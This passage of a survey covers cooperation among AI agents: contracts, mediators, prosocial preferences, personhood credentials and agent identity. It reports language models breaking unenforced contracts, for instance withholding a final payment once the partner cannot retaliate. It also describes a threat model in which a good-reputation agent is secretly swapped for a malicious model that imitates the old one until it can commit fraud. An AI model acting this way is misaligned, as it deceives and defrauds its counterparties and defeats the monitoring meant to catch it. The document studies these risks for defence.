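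The simulation carried out every transfer automatically, so no agent could break a contract. The designers also decided what each contract could depend on. In Harvest, for example, the contract penalised agents for eating an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) also favours contracts that only transfer rewards, because a contract that prescribes actions may need terms for every combination of actions in every situation.

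Contracts also did well with language models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four social dilemmas and told them to maximise their own points. The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation they achieved on average:

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One-off game | 7% |
| New partners, with their own and their earlier partners' histories | 23% |
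| New partners, with their own histories only | 32% |
| Repeated game with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

A mediator is a program that plays on behalf of any agent that asks, following a rule all the agents know in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could cooperate if both agents use it and defect if only one does. If an agent's partner uses the mediator, the agent gets a payoff of 3 by using it too and at most 1 by playing for itself. If the partner doesn't use it, the mediator defects for the agent, which is the agent's best move anyway. This arrangement requires no deposits or payments, but both agents have to trust the program to follow its rule.

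Reputation did much worse in CoopEval than in ALIGN, where prompts hinted that a bad report could affect an agent's later treatment. The models in CoopEval saw up to three past rounds but used them poorly, cooperating less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

### Contracts without enforcement

Agents often break contracts that nobody enforces. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language models act as customer or supplier under an 11-week contract, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. Each model's partner was a program that kept to the contract as long as the model did. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't solve the problem.

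GPT-5.6 Sol had the 90% rate when it played the customer. It typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the goods, when the supplier could no longer retaliate. Escrow would help because the customer would have to deposit the last payment before the last delivery.

The prompts had told the models simply to maximise their own gains. When Sajja and colleagues forbade them to break the contract first, or told them that they would deal with the same partner again, the rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. A company can put such instructions in its own agent's prompt, but it cannot control the prompts of the agents it deals with.

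A contract written as code can enforce itself, but only on matters the code can check. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested contracts ranging from ones that compile to code to ones in ordinary language that someone has to interpret. They found that contracts the agents negotiated themselves could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading.

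### Tasks in which helping already pays

Some tasks need no enforcement because each agent does best by helping. *Co-Utility* (Domingo-Ferrer, Soria-Comas and Ciobotaru, 2015) defines a protocol as co-utile if self-interested agents will follow it without having to reveal their preferences.

In the example, people don't want a search engine to learn their interests. An agent can send a query itself or ask another agent to send it. The model measures privacy by the entropy of the queries an agent has sent, which is highest when they are spread evenly over topics.

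Suppose A has sent six queries about health and two about cars, and B has sent two about health and six about cars. Both have an entropy of 0.81 bits. A now has another query about health. If A sends it, A's entropy falls to 0.76. If B sends it, A's entropy stays at 0.81 and B's rises to 0.92. B therefore gains by helping, and A gains by asking as long as it doesn't mind the delay. Neither needs to know who the other is or whether it has helped anyone before.

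This works only because the other agent's query is useful to B. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues give a counterexample, the internet rule that computers should send data more slowly when the network is congested. In their model, two computers that obey get a bandwidth of 2 each. If only one obeys, it gets 1 and the other gets 3, and if neither obeys, both get 1. A computer never gains by obeying, so the rule isn't co-utile. The same is true of cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

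Even for the search example, the model omits the temptation to return a false answer, because B can only send the query or decline. It also omits the risk to B if a stranger's query is embarrassing or illegal.

### Agents that care about others

Developers can also change the agents' objectives. A prosocial agent adds a fraction a of its partner's payoff to its own. Suppose each agent gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and when only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. If a is above 1/3, a prosocial agent does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does. At a = 0.5, for example, mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 to it, while exploiting a cooperator is worth 4.

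The same preference leaves the agent open to exploitation. Against a stranger that always defects, cooperating is worth 0 + 2 = 2 to the agent and defecting is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so it keeps cooperating and earns nothing while the stranger earns 4 each time. In a mixed population, an agent with no concern for others earns 1 more per encounter than a prosocial one, whatever the proportions, so owners who compare profits have a reason to switch to selfish agents.

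An agent that dislikes inequality is harder to exploit. Suppose it subtracts half of any difference between its own payoff and its partner's. Exploiting a cooperator is now worth 4 − 2 = 2, so it would rather cooperate and get 3. Cooperating with a defector is worth 0 − 2 = −2, so it would rather defect and get 1. But in a one-off encounter it has to choose without knowing what the stranger will do. With these numbers, it should cooperate only if it thinks the stranger is more than 75% likely to do so.

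Most methods of this kind require agents to see one another's rewards, which strangers can't do. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learned what it found rewarding and used this to estimate how well the others were doing. The estimates were good enough for agents to cooperate in three games, including Clean Up.

Some agents still did far more than their share. In Clean Up, a group of five prosocial agents that saw one another's true rewards picked 1,530 apples, the most of any group. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Agents that disliked inequality and estimated those rewards instead picked about 12% fewer apples but shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. That version collapsed when agents could see only part of the map. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced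 Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines the two kinds of preference, so that altruism makes agents contribute and fairness makes them respond to one another.

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) argues that purely prosocial training is risky because the agents never meet a defector, so nobody knows how they will react to one. In his method, agents share random amounts of reward in each training episode and get only unreliable information about who shares with whom. An agent therefore has to judge from its partner's behaviour whether that partner is a friend.

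Baker then tested the agents in the ordinary game, where each kept its own reward. They cooperated with one another and defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. In a group of three, an agent that had only watched a player's earlier games usually treated that player the way the player had treated others. Agents trained without the uncertainty never learned to do this.

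These agents avoid exploitation by reacting to what they have seen, so they still need some record, even if only in their own memory. All the tests used repeated games with few agents. In a one-off encounter with a stranger, the agents have nothing to react to, and Baker writes that the method is no silver bullet.

### One credential per person

The remaining option is to make a user's separate encounters linkable again. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose digital credentials that show a user is a real person without showing which one. An issuer, such as a government, checks people offline and gives each at most one credential. The holder proves they have a credential with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each website sees a lasting pseudonym that works only there, so the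 site can ban a cheat without learning the cheat's name.

Even if websites and issuers pool their data, they shouldn't be able to link a person's pseudonyms. That protects privacy, but it also lets someone banned from one marketplace start with a clean record in another. The credentials limit how many pseudonyms a person can have, though not necessarily to one. If a website accepts five issuers, one person may get five accounts, which is still far fewer than the thousands that a Sybil attack can use.

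Adler and colleagues acknowledge that such a system might exclude people who lack the right documents, discourage free speech among those who doubt its privacy, give issuers too much power, and be subject to attacks and errors. They recommend having several issuers, so that people can choose between government documents, biometrics and other kinds of proof. They also warn that without such credentials, institutions may turn to systems that link everything people do online to their legal identity. These arguments are reasonable, but cryptography can't help someone whom every issuer turns away, or stop people from selling their credentials.

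Companies are already introducing products of this kind. World, an identity project known for a biometric scanner called the Orb, launched tools for banks in October 2026. They combine checks that a live person is present with cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). *Denne løsningen skal «bevise» at du er et menneske* (Knudsen, 2026) reports that World's ID is also coming to the video-call service Zoom. A month before the bank launch, World released an open-source toolkit for zero-knowledge proofs (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*). The toolkit addresses what websites learn about a user, which may not reassure people who object to biometric scans at all.

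### Tying an agent to its owner

A credential for people doesn't by itself identify an AI agent. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that agents have no body to scan and cost almost nothing to copy. It suggests tying an agent's identity instead to a fingerprint of the model, a statement from the operator, or collateral the operator can lose. A fingerprint alone would not distinguish copies of the same model, which is another reason to count owners instead of agents.

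*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that security researchers could trace over 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents per person. The framework recommends tying each agent to a verified owner in a way others can see, so that a reputation system can disregard praise between agents with the same owner.

Payment companies have begun to build parts of this. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets merchants and banks recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, makes a purchase. Jadhav (2026), in *Proof, Superfluid test reusable identity for AI-agent wallet*, reports that the identity company Proof and Superfluid Finance are testing credentials that agents present when they propose a payment from a digital wallet. Burt (2026), in *Biometrics bridge human authorization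 and AI agent activity*, reports that the company Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents. Knowing that a person approved a payment helps settle who is responsible, but a stranger still can't tell from it whether the agent is honest.

Outside such platforms, no widely trusted body issues identities to agents, so people who run agents on their own computers have nobody to ask for one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that cancelling a credential is difficult when no central provider is in touch with everyone who might check it. Current systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which doesn't suit agents that run for a long time.

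Accountability also conflicts with the privacy that personhood credentials offer. If nobody can trace a pseudonym to a person, a marketplace can ban the owner of a fraudulent agent, but the victim can't sue. As a compromise, an independent party could hold the owner's name and release it only under a court order. Owners would then have to trust that party, and a deposit might be simpler where possible losses are small.

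### When the model behind the name changes

An owner can also replace the model that runs an agent but keep the agent's name, so that its record describes a different program. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a cheat could register an agent, earn it a good reputation and then secretly swap in a malicious model.

An agent's behaviour can change with its model, instructions or tools. Suppose an agent has 98 good encounters and no bad ones, which gives it a beta score of 0.99. If its new model always cheats, partners with a threshold of 0.8 will accept 24 bad deals before they stop. Deleting the record at every update would prevent this, but the score would drop to 0.5. Honest owners would then have a reason to delay or hide updates, even ones that make their agents safer.

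Giving the old evidence less weight is a reasonable compromise. If the marketplace keeps a tenth of that weight after an update, the agent's record counts as 9.8 good encounters and its score is 0.92. Partners will still deal with it, but two bad deals will lower the score below 0.8. The marketplace could keep a separate record for the owner at full weight, because the owner chose both models and remains responsible for them.

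The marketplace first has to know that the model has changed. Ramil and colleagues propose an identity with four parts:

1. a code computed from the model, which changes if the model does
2. a profile of how the agent normally behaves
3. cryptographic keys that prove control of the name
4. a signed, time-limited authorisation from a human owner

The second part is needed because an owner could register one model and run another. The system flags a possible swap if the agent's behaviour no longer fits the registered model. However, a new model could imitate the old one until it has a chance to commit a single large fraud. The first part is also incomplete, because an owner can make an honest agent dishonest by changing only its instructions.
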